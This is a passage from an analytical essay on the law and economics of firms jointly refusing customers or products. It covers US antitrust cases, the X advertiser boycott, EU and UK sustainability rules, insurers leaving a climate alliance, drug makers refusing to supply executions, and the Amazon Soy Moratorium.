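The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was an association of dress designers and manufacturers who objected to cheap copies of their dresses. They agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and textile makers joined them. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to hear disputes, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. These measures gave it most of what a collective refusal needs to keep its participants honest. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court counted them against the Guild because they made it a kind of government outside the government. The Court held that private firms could not join together to police copying, even if copying a dress were unlawful in every state.

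The Supreme Court also rejected safety as a justification in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that assumes competition is itself unreasonable, and that anyone who thinks competition harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress.

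The main obstacle in American law to a refusal with a public purpose is that firms must defend it by its effect on competition. Suppose ten chemical firms agree to stop selling a pesticide that kills a few farm workers every year. They can argue that the agreement helps competition, perhaps because buyers will trust the industry's other products more. They can't defend it just by arguing that the lives are worth more than the lost sales, even though most people would find that the obvious argument.

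A few decisions leave a little room for agreements with a social purpose. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give students financial aid only according to need, so that they would not bid against each other for the best applicants. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have considered more fully MIT's argument that the policy let more poor students attend before condemning the agreement. But the court tied that argument to the quality and choice available to students, which competition law recognises as benefits, and the case settled before the argument could be tested again. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that college sports deserved special treatment for their social value, and again said that such requests should go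 to Congress.

### Political boycotts and petitions

In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants. They wanted, among other things, desegregated public facilities and black police officers. The merchants sued and won about $1.25 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed and held that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech and assembly, protects the nonviolent parts of a political boycott. States may regulate economic activity, but the residents were seeking rights the Constitution already promised them and were not trying to take business from the merchants.

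Eight years later, a group of lawyers tried to use the same protection. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., handled most of the city's work defending poor people accused of crimes, for fees of $20 to $30 an hour. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more, and within about two weeks the city raised the rate to $35. Many people, including some city officials, thought the old fees were far too low and that defendants suffered as a result. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. Unlike the residents of Claiborne County, the lawyers had the immediate aim of raising their own pay.

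Firms that refuse a customer on principle resemble the residents in expecting to gain nothing, but they resemble the lawyers in being competitors who withhold what they normally sell. An unselfish political motive may not be enough to protect them. In 1980 American dockworkers, who wanted nothing for themselves, refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an unlawful boycott and that the First Amendment did not protect it. The case arose under labour law, so it doesn't settle how antitrust law would treat these firms.

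Firms take much less legal risk when they lobby together for a ban than when they agree on one privately. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to genuine attempts to influence legislation, even when the lobbyists want to injure a competitor. Firms can therefore jointly ask the government to impose a ban that competition law might not let them agree on among themselves.

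### Safety standards

Industries write thousands of technical standards, and a standard that everyone follows is in effect an agreement not to make or buy products that fail it. American courts usually accept such agreements because standards let products work together and let buyers know which are safe. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) marks one limit.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited about 230 people, paid for them to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that influencing the code was lobbying, since governments would adopt it. The Supreme Court disagreed and left them liable for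 the plastic pipe maker's losses. It said private standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

A group of firms could apply this by having independent experts define a dangerous product by its measurable properties, publishing the reasons, and letting any producer apply for approval. Each firm would then decide for itself whether to follow the standard. Any further restriction, such as forbidding members to deal with anyone who ignores the standard, would bring the group closer to the Fashion Originators' Guild. It also helps if the standard covers how to make or sell something safely. A standard that rules out making the product at all does little to improve products, which makes the case difficult to distinguish from *Professional Engineers*.

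### The advertisers that left X

Two disputes about advertising are now testing many of these rules. In 2019 members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to keep brands away from harmful and misleading content. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and relaxed its content rules, many large companies stopped advertising there. In August 2024 X sued the WFA and several of its members, claiming they had withheld billions of dollars through an illegal boycott. Within days the WFA said it would wind GARM down.

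The advertisers said that each of them had reacted independently to the changes at X. Judge Jane Boyle, of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 on other grounds, holding that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to let a competing social media company corner the market for advertising space (Mekelburg, *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*). She wrote that the advertisers "merely decided that they would not buy from X for their own advertising needs" (quoted in MediaPost, *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so X can't file the same claims again, according to Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods.

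If this reasoning stands, buyers who refuse together for reasons of their own would benefit, because they could lose a private suit only if they were also trying to shut out somebody's competitor. But the reasoning has drawn several criticisms. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, objects that a boycott can also harm a trading partner. The engineers' clients, the city that paid the defence lawyers and the insurers who wanted X-rays were all trading partners of the people who combined against them, and none were competitors.

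The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues more narrowly that antitrust injury is a test of who may sue. A court applying it should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the reduction in competition. On that assumption, X's lost sales qualify as antitrust injury. The institute says the judge confused this test with the separate question of whether the boycott reduced competition. It takes no position on whether X should win, and X may well lose because the judge also found that it had failed to allege any harm to competition.

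X and the WFA settled on 29 July 2026, and the WFA promised not to bring back GARM or set up anything similar (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026). X's appeal against the individual advertisers continued. In August the Justice Department filed a brief arguing that the judge had got antitrust injury wrong (Koenig, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*, 2026). In early November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other advertisers told the appeals court that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Perlman, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, 2026).

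The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had meanwhile acted against the agencies that buy advertising space for brands. It allowed Omnicom to buy a rival agency, Interpublic (IPG), for $13.5 billion, on conditions it made final in September 2025. Under the order, Omnicom may not deny advertising money to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint unless a client expressly and individually tells it to, and a monitor checks that it complies, according to the FTC (2025). The exception follows the distinction in *Colgate*, since a brand may still avoid any website it likes if it decides on its own.

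In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleged that since 2018 the agencies had worked through GARM and another trade group to adopt a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that websites falling below it for "misinformation" risked losing all advertising. It argued that agencies should compete to offer clients better and cheaper ways of avoiding unsuitable sites, and that the common standard ended this competition. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*. Their orders last ten years, according to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*. A sixth agency, Havas, accepted a similar order in June, and the FTC says all of the "Big Six" are now under such orders. The federal court approved the orders.

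X lost in the same federal district where the commission obtained everything it asked for, partly because private plaintiffs must prove antitrust injury and the commission does not. The agencies also chose to settle, so no judge had to decide whether the commission's theory was right, and only one commissioner voted on the April complaint. The orders bind the six agencies but set no precedent. The litigation is not quite over. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says that the commission's investigation and the Omnicom settlement have harmed it. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that an appeals court in Washington questioned the company's lawyer on 6 October 2026 about what that harm was.

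Under the commission's theory, a shared list of unacceptable customers or products can itself count as the harm in other industries too, because firms might otherwise have competed over whose list was best.

### What European and British law would accept

The European Union's counterpart to Section 1 is Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that it can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, and that fines can be as high as 10% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty has a written exemption. Article 101(3) allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

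- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it;
- the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the European Commission approved a collective refusal by nearly all the makers of washing machines sold in Europe, who had agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. The cheapest machines would disappear from the shops, but the Commission expected buyers to recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. An American court would have struggled to give the environmental benefits any weight, and might have replied to the argument about electricity bills that buyers who wanted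 an efficient machine could already choose one.

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines of 2023 have a chapter on sustainability agreements, a term that covers human rights and animal welfare as well as pollution and climate. Some agreements fall outside the ban. Firms may, for example, agree to ensure that they and their suppliers obey a precise prohibition in a binding international treaty, such as one on child labour, that a signatory state does not enforce. The guidelines also describe conditions under which a sustainability standard, which may include phasing out a product, is unlikely to raise concerns. The process must be open, nobody may force outsiders to comply, and participants must be free to go further than the standard requires. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants must have no more than 20% of the market.

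A standard that fails those conditions can still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), and its benefits can include collective ones such as cleaner air. But the benefits must reach the consumers who pay for them. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their benefit counts. European shoppers who buy cotton grown with less water and fewer chemicals may live thousands of kilometres from the fields, and the benefit to people near the fields does not make up for the higher price the shoppers pay. The shoppers' willingness to pay for cotton grown this way does count if the firms can prove it.

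The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority went further in its 2023 Green Agreements Guidance, though only for climate change. When an agreement reduces greenhouse gas emissions, the authority will count the benefits to everyone in the country, including people who never buy the product.

The EU and British approaches can give opposite results. Suppose boiler makers agree to drop their dirtiest model. A million buyers each pay £10 more and save £4 on fuel. The lower emissions are worth £60 million to the country, and the buyers, who make up a twentieth of the population, receive £3 million of that. Together the buyers pay £10 million more and gain £7 million, so the agreement fails on the EU's approach. The British approach counts the whole £60 million, which brings the benefits to £64 million against a cost of £10 million, so the agreement passes this part of the test.

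The British authority also lets firms ask it for informal advice on a proposed agreement, and it will not fine firms that follow the advice in good faith. But its guidance covers only environmental aims, so firms that refused a customer because of its human rights record would have to rely on the ordinary exemption.

Neither system permits everything that firms describe as restraint. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. This was also a joint refusal to build something, but it saved the firms money and harmed the public.

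### The insurers that left their alliance

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in 2021 under United Nations auspices. Its members, about thirty at the peak, pledged to bring the emissions associated with the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that insurers had very little room to pursue climate goals together without material antitrust risks and that it would pursue its own goals alone. Zurich and Hannover Re followed within weeks. In May, 23 American state attorneys general sent the members a letter questioning whether the alliance was legal, and before the end of the month Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz had also left. The alliance closed in 2024.

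No court ever ruled on the alliance. Its members had not agreed to refuse any particular customer, and each was supposed to set its own targets. A good defence might well have succeeded, but it would have taken years and put the insurers' American business at risk. Insurance in the United States is partly exempt from federal antitrust law, but Congress excluded boycotts from the exemption, so it probably didn't reassure them. Hua and Belfield had observed that legal uncertainty could dissuade companies from cooperating even when investigations and fines were only possibilities, and the insurers seem to be an example.

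Companies may have had other reasons for leaving. Members were due to publish their first targets by the end of July 2023, so a company that left in May avoided an awkward commitment as well as the risk of a lawsuit. Republican politicians had also made belonging to a climate alliance bad for business in some states. But the legal risk was at least serious enough for Munich Re to give it as the reason.

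Most of the companies that left were European. The British guidance, published five months after the May departures, gives an agreement not to finance or insure fossil fuel producers as an example of a climate agreement covered by its more generous test. The guidance was of limited use to insurers with American customers, because a company that operates in several countries has to comply with the strictest country's rules. Brazilian competition law can likewise limit what traders with European customers agree to, as the Brazilian competition authority's proceedings over the Amazon soy agreement show.

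### Why the law cannot bring in holdouts

Competition law can apply to foreign firms, but only if they take part in an agreement. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), nineteen American states and several private plaintiffs accused insurers and London reinsurers of agreeing to refuse certain kinds of liability cover, including pollution cover. The London firms replied that British law allowed their conduct. The Supreme Court let the case against them go ahead because they had intentionally affected the American market and British law did not require them to refuse cover.

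A foreign firm that never joined the refusal does not break any country's competition law by filling the orders. Competition law is meant to encourage rivals to do this. No competition authority can order the firm to turn a customer away, and if the firm is dominant, an authority is more likely to order it to sell. Competition law can therefore reduce coverage by preventing participants from agreeing, but it cannot reduce leakage.

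The effect is worst where a buyer needs only one willing supplier, because the suppliers are unlikely to all refuse unless something links their decisions. An agreement is the most direct link. Without one, the firms have to hope that facing the same public or hearing from the same experts will lead them to the same decision.

The law also becomes stricter as a refusal becomes more effective. Under *Northwest Stationers*, firms' market power counts against them, and the EU's conditions for standards that raise prices can be met only if the participants have no more than 20% of the market. A refusal by firms with 20% of supply would cut total use by just under 5%, assuming the same demand and holdout supply as in the earlier example (d = 0.5 and e = 2).

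Participants might try to pressure the holdouts by refusing to buy from them or by cutting off any distributor who carries their goods. This could work, especially if a holdout depends on the participants for parts. But it closely resembles what Broadway-Hale did to Klor's, and it is the kind of boycott that American courts are still most likely to condemn without considering the reasons for it. The firms can instead ask their governments to act, and *Noerr* protects them if they ask together. A government can ban the product at home, restrict exports of the parts or negotiate a treaty with the country where the holdouts operate. AI developers who want to slow down together face the same choice between an agreement of their own and a joint request to the state.

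## Drug makers that refused to supply executions

Lethal injection uses ordinary hospital drugs in fatal doses, and American prisons used to get them from the same distributors as hospitals. By 2008 at least 30 of the 36 states that used the method gave the same three drugs, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). Sodium thiopental, a barbiturate, made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralysed the muscles, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. Drug makers then came out one after another against the use of their products in executions. By May 2016 all 25 makers of potential execution drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). American prisons still carried out 47 executions in 2025, more than in any year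 since 2009.

### How the makers withdrew

Hospira, an Illinois company, was the only American maker of thiopental. It suspended production in the United States in 2009 and planned to resume at a plant in Liscate, Italy. The Italian authorities demanded a guarantee that nobody would use the drug to execute prisoners, according to Newsday's *U.S. company ends production of lethal drug*. Hospira replied that it could not prevent diversion to prisons, Correctional News reported in *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). To avoid supplying prisons, it left the thiopental market entirely on 21 January 2011. Newer drugs had largely replaced thiopental, but the American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that it was still a first choice in many cases, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

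States turned to another barbiturate, pentobarbital. Oklahoma used it first, in December 2010, and states reportedly used it in all 43 executions in 2012. Its maker, the Danish company Lundbeck, sold it to treat severe epilepsy. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using it for executions, and by May 2011 none had answered, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2011), an American non-profit that compiles data on executions and criticises how states apply the death penalty. On 1 July, after what The Hindu called enormous pressure from campaign groups and investors, Lundbeck announced that it would change how it distributed the drug.

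The European Union tightened its export rules in December 2011. For drugs that also have medical uses, exporters need prior authorisation for every shipment, as a law professor explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end*. This is a licensing requirement, although DW's *Pfizer bans use of lethal injection drugs* (2016) describes it as a ban on exporting a sedative.

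Pfizer was the last large drug maker to refuse to supply executions. On 13 May 2016 it restricted the sale of seven products, having acquired several potential execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016) quotes a description of Pfizer as the "last remaining open-market source" of such drugs.

### Controlling a drug after it leaves the factory

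Lundbeck had never sold pentobarbital directly to prisons, so it could not cut off their supply just by refusing to sell to them, and it warned that it could give no guarantees, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions* (2011). Normally a maker sells to a wholesaler, who fills orders from any licensed buyer, and the maker may not learn who the buyer was. Since the maker has no contract with the prison, it can only write a restriction into its contracts with its own customers and require them to pass the restriction on.

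Lundbeck went further and replaced sales through wholesalers with a "drop-ship" system. It sold directly to hospitals, and a single distributor, Cardinal Health, reviewed and shipped the orders. Each hospital had to sign a form promising not to use the drug for capital punishment or resell it. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that anyone who broke the promise would lose access to the drug. A hospital with epileptic patients would not risk losing it for one small sale to a prison.

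The industry already distributed about 9% of drug products this way, often costly cancer treatments or drugs in low demand, according to the Associated Press. A consultant quoted in the same report said the system would let Lundbeck prove it had done everything it could. Lundbeck mainly wanted to avoid taking part, so that proof was useful even if some of the drug still reached prisons.

Pfizer continued to sell through wholesalers but limited their number. It sold the seven products only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injection, according to Healthcare Packaging. Other makers put similar clauses in their standard contracts or asked for written assurances, as their statements in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"* show. Reprieve, a London human rights group, had pressed Lundbeck and other companies to act.

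The drug makers' contracts bind wholesalers and hospitals, but not a prison that gets the drug anyway. In 2017 the wholesaler McKesson sold the Arkansas prison department a paralysing drug made by Pfizer. McKesson said the department had misled it about the purpose, refunded the money and sued to get the drug back. The Arkansas Supreme Court let the state proceed, and the state executed four men in eight days. In Nevada the following year, hours before a scheduled execution, the drug company Alvogen persuaded a judge to forbid the use of its sedative. The execution never took place.

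### Where the states went instead

Some states bought drugs abroad. Dream Pharma, a wholesaler in West London, supplied thiopental to six of them until the British government banned such sales, according to the ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior*. Nebraska bought a supply from India. States also shared stock with one another, and one Arkansas prison official drove to Tennessee and Texas to collect some, Global Issues reported in *U.S.: Lethal Injection Treads Murky Ethical Waters* (2011). In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had to stop imports of unapproved thiopental, which ended most of these imports. Nebraska tried again in 2015, paying an Indian dealer $54,400 for drugs that never arrived.

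Compounding pharmacies proved a better source. They mix medicines to order, normally for patients who need an unusual dose or form. They don't need FDA approval for each product, so none of them is among Dyer's 25 makers. A pharmacy that can get the raw ingredient can make pentobarbital in its own laboratory. An execution takes only a few grams, so one willing pharmacy can supply a whole state.

Missouri tried several of these options in one year. In July 2013 its attorney general told a court that the state might bring back the gas chamber (Flatow, 2013, *How International Opposition To The Death Penalty Is Pushing State Officials*). Missouri then planned to use propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals rely on every day and import largely from Europe. The EU was considering export controls on the drug, so the governor dropped the plan in October to protect the supply for surgery.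 In November the state used compounded pentobarbital, and the next year it executed ten people.

Publicity can embarrass a small pharmacy as easily as Pfizer, perhaps more easily. When reporters identified the Houston-area pharmacy that had made pentobarbital for Texas in 2013, its owner complained that he had expected the sale to stay quiet and asked for the drug back, but Texas kept it. State legislatures responded by hiding the suppliers. Georgia made their identity a "confidential state secret" in 2013, and in a 2018 report the Death Penalty Information Center counted thirteen states that had passed new secrecy laws since 2011. Lawmakers are still adding to these laws. In 2026 Kentucky and Idaho exempted their execution procedures from the usual rules for making regulations, according to Davis Vanguard's *American Juries Continue to Reject Death Penalty as States Expand Secrecy* (2026).

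The price of execution drugs rose steeply. In 2012 Texas officials said the drugs for one execution had cost about $83 with thiopental and about $1,287 with pentobarbital. The Guardian reported that Arizona spent $1.5 million on a thousand one-gram vials of pentobarbital in 2020. In 2025 Indiana's governor said a dose cost up to $300,000, and by then the state had spent about $600,000 on doses that expired unused. He said he did not want to stockpile the drug at that price, but Indiana carried out another execution that October. Demand in these states barely responded, even when the price was thousands of times what Texas had once paid.

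Other states changed the drug or the method of execution. Florida replaced pentobarbital with midazolam, a sedative, in October 2013, and Oklahoma followed in 2014. In January 2024 Alabama executed Kenneth Smith by making him breathe nitrogen through a mask, and in 2025 both Alabama and Louisiana used the gas, according to JURIST's *US juries increasingly rejecting death penalty* (2025). By then, three large suppliers, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, had barred the sale of nitrogen for executions. But nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and many firms sell it, so those refusals were unlikely to stop states from using it. South Carolina executed three people by firing squad in 2025, and Idaho's governor signed a law making the firing squad that state's main method, as Scripps News reported in *A look at the history of firing squad executions in the US*.

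### What happened to the number of executions

The table lists executions and new death sentences alongside the main changes in drug supply. Execution figures up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026), and nearly all the sentencing figures come from an earlier edition, Death Penalty Information Center (2025). The 2026 count comes from the Associated Press article *Man set to be put to death for a police officer's killing* and ends the day before an execution planned for 1 December.

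| Year | Executions | New death sentences | Supply and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 118 | Hospira suspends US production |
| 2010 | 46 | 114 | First use of pentobarbital |
| 2011 | 43 | 85 | Hospira exits; Lundbeck and EU controls |
| 2012 | 43 | 82 | |
| 2013 | 39 | 83 | Midazolam; compounded pentobarbital |
| 2014 | 35 | 74 | |
| 2015 | 28 | 49 | |
| 2016 | 20 | 31 | Pfizer's controls |
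| 2017 | 23 | 39 | |
| 2018 | 25 | 43 | |
| 2019 | 22 | 34 | |
| 2020 | 17 | 18 | |
| 2021 | 11 | 18 | |
| 2022 | 18 | 21 | |
| 2023 | 24 | 21 | |
| 2024 | 25 | 26 | First use of nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | 23 | |
| 2026 | 39 | – | |

Executions fell by more than half between 2009 and 2019, but they had been falling before the shortage. They peaked at 98 in 1999 and dropped from 85 in 2000 to 46 in 2010, or about 6% a year. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 308 executions during the years of refusal from 2011 to 2019. There were 278, about 30 fewer. This is a crude estimate, since the old decline might have levelled off or sped up for other reasons. The timing also makes it harder to credit the drug makers. Executions stayed almost exactly on the old trend from 2011 to 2014, when both barbiturates disappeared from the regular market, and the whole gap opened from 2015 onwards.

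By then Oklahoma had also badly botched an execution, in 2014, and states were pausing to rewrite their procedures. In *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, Berger (2020) cites one scholar's count of twelve states where lethal injection problems of all kinds had put executions on hold. Berger also notes that some states went on executing regularly, so the drugs were obtainable. The shortage may have been partly an excuse in states with lukewarm support for the death penalty, where he suspects officials had little incentive to try hard to find the drugs.

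The drop in death sentences left fewer prisoners to execute, but this can explain little of the fall in executions. Prisoners often wait decades, so most people executed in 2016 had been sentenced long before the shortage. Death row shrank by only about a fifth between 2001 and the start of 2016, from 3,726 people to 2,943, while yearly executions fell from 66 to 20. But the drop in sentences also reflects declining interest in the death penalty among the public and prosecutors, which probably reduced executions too.

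Executions were low in 2007 and 2008 because they stopped for about seven months while the Supreme Court considered a challenge to lethal injection, as the Associated Press explained in *US death penalty and execution drugs* (2016). The 52 executions of 2009 probably include some delayed by the halt, which makes the later fall look steeper. Since then the Court has mostly sided with the states. In 2025 it denied all 34 requests to postpone an execution, according to Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026). The pandemic accounts for much of the drop in 2020 and 2021.

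The recent rise in executions shows how much depends on political will. Florida went from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide. By the end of November 2026, it had carried out 20 of that year's 39 executions. The rest of the country had 24 executions in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 19 in the first eleven months of 2026. Similarly, the federal government had executed nobody since 2003, then obtained pentobarbital and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021.

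The refusals had their largest effect in particular states. In South Carolina they caused a long delay. The state carried out no executions for thirteen years after 2011, and its officials said they had contacted possible suppliers more than 1,300 times. In 2023 the legislature made suppliers' identities secret. The state obtained pentobarbital within about four months and resumed executions in 2024. The refusals have so far helped to stop executions in Ohio, which has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor said in 2019 that drug companies might stop selling medicines to other state agencies if the prisons used their products.

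### Why the makers held and the pharmacies sold

The makers had almost nothing to gain by selling. If every state had paid the Texas price of $1,287 per execution, the drugs for all 43 executions in 2012 would have cost about $55,000, too little to matter to a company of Pfizer's size. In the repeated game described earlier, this puts the threshold for staying in a refusal close to zero. Concerns about reputation and investors also gave the makers reason to refuse. Robert Dunham, then head of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Prison Legal News that companies don't want a life-saving drug associated with death, and that its use in executions is "bad for business".

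Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that foreign opposition to the death penalty reached American prisons through the drug market. In their account, which Berger quotes, European governments were the "true instigators" and private firms their agents. Italy's demand of Hospira fits this account well, but Pfizer's decision fits it less well because Pfizer is an American company. Berger describes drug companies, investors, doctors, regulators and activists, most of whom acted for their own reasons and rarely coordinated.

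The drug makers refused separately, which also kept their legal risk low, because parallel refusals without an agreement are lawful. FDAnews' *Drugmaker Ends Sales to U.S. Prisons* reports that Hikma, a British company, stopped selling one injectable barbiturate directly to American prisons in 2013. Lundbeck had acted two years earlier, and Pfizer acted three years later. Each maker gave up so little by refusing alone that it didn't need a rival's promise first.

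For a compounding pharmacy, the income from supplying executions outweighed the risk to its reputation. The makers' refusals had raised the price of a dose enough to matter to a small business, so a buyer who was worth almost nothing to Pfizer could be a pharmacy's best customer. Secrecy laws also prevented most of the damage to the pharmacy's reputation.

### The argument over worse methods

Supporters of the death penalty say that the refusals hurt the people they were supposed to help. The prisoners in *Glossip* accepted that pentobarbital reliably makes a person unable to feel pain. When Oklahoma could no longer get it, the state switched to midazolam, which the prisoners argued was too weak. Justice Samuel Alito asked at the hearing whether courts should tolerate a "guerilla war against the death penalty" that kept painless drugs from the states. SCOTUSblog's *A major setback for the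 antidemocratic war of attrition* similarly argues that opponents who could not win through the political process attacked the drug supply instead.

Some critics of capital punishment accept part of this. Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, attributes the new methods, including nitrogen, to officials' determination to continue executions despite the shortage. Denno (2014) found that states kept changing their procedures to suit the drugs they could get, and that this raised the risk of failure. In June 2026 a federal court permanently barred Alabama from executing one prisoner, Jeffery Lee, with nitrogen, holding that the method was cruel and unusual.

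Lain (2026) replies that lethal injection never worked well. She argues that prisoners had been dying slowly and painfully since the method began, and that for much of that time nobody could show it. If she is right, the old drugs were a poor standard of comparison, but the new ones could still be worse.

The best-known failures also had causes other than the choice of drug. When Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett in 2014, he began to move and speak after a doctor had declared him unconscious, and he died about 43 minutes after the first injection. The execution team had spent nearly an hour trying to find a vein, and the drugs leaked into the surrounding tissue. Investigators called the failed IV line the greatest single factor. Alabama executed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen after failing to execute him by injection in 2022 because staff could not find a usable vein, a problem that a supply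 of thiopental would not have solved.

The restrictions also harmed patients. Riley, in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, argues that they pushed people seeking a lawful assisted death towards unregulated and dangerous alternatives. Lundbeck's system limited such harm better than Hospira's exit did, because hospitals could still order the drug.

The worse methods count against the refusals to different degrees, depending on what each party wanted. A campaigner who wanted to spare prisoners suffering has to weigh the executions prevented or delayed against the pain that midazolam and nitrogen may have added to other executions. A drug company that wanted no part in killing has reason to regret the harsher substitutes, but would not start selling again because of them.

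## Soy traders that refused crops from newly cleared Amazon land

In July 2006 the companies that bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon promised not to buy soy from newly cleared land. They agreed on a single rule and checked compliance by satellite, whereas the drug makers each decided separately to stop selling to prisons. The Amazon Soy Moratorium, as the pact was called, lasted almost twenty years and probably saved a lot of forest. It collapsed in January 2026, when most of the traders left just as the state of Mato Grosso began to deny tax benefits to participants.

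### How the traders blocked a farm

Farmers added about a million hectares of soy in the Amazon between 2001 and 2006. On May Day 2004, protesters gathered in the river port of Santarém at the new grain terminal of Cargill, the largest American grain trader, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). In 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of clearing, and also blamed the supermarkets and fast food chains that used the soy. Within about two months, the trade associations for vegetable oil makers (ABIOVE) and grain exporters (ANEC) announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared Amazon land. They kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016.

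The ban first applied to land cleared after 24 July 2006. The traders later moved the date to 22 July 2008, to match a date in Brazil's revised Forest Code, the law that limits clearing on private land.

A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared new fields with the government's satellite record of clearing. The monitoring covered only cleared patches larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. Those municipalities held 98% of the soy area in 2018/19, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. A public registry of rural properties showed whose land it was. The group then listed the offending farms, and every trader had to consult the list before buying.

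The pact covered only the fields where soy grew. A farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the same property for cattle and go on selling soy to the traders. But the traders would never buy soy later grown on that pasture, because the land had been cleared after the cut-off date. This gave speculators less reason to clear forest for cattle and then sell the land to soy farmers.

Farmers mostly complied with the pact. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) reported that by 2014 the traders had excluded 115 properties in Mato Grosso, while at least 627 soy properties there had cleared forest in violation of the Forest Code. The comparison somewhat favors the pact because, unlike the Forest Code, it did not apply to the whole property.

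### Measuring the effect on clearing

Gibbs and colleagues found that nearly 30% of new soy area came directly from forest in the two years before the pact. By 2014 the share was about 1%, even though farmers had added another 1.3 million hectares of soy. This is good evidence that farmers stopped planting soy on freshly cleared forest land. It is much weaker evidence that more forest survived, since ranchers could have cleared the same trees for cattle. The government was also cracking down on clearing at the time, and deforestation had been falling since 2004.

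Later events make it harder to give the government all the credit. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, weakened environmental enforcement, but farmers still planted little soy on newly cleared forest. Of the 6 million hectares of soy added under the pact up to 2024, only 4% replaced forest, according to CSR/UFMG (2026), a remote sensing centre at the Federal University of Minas Gerais.

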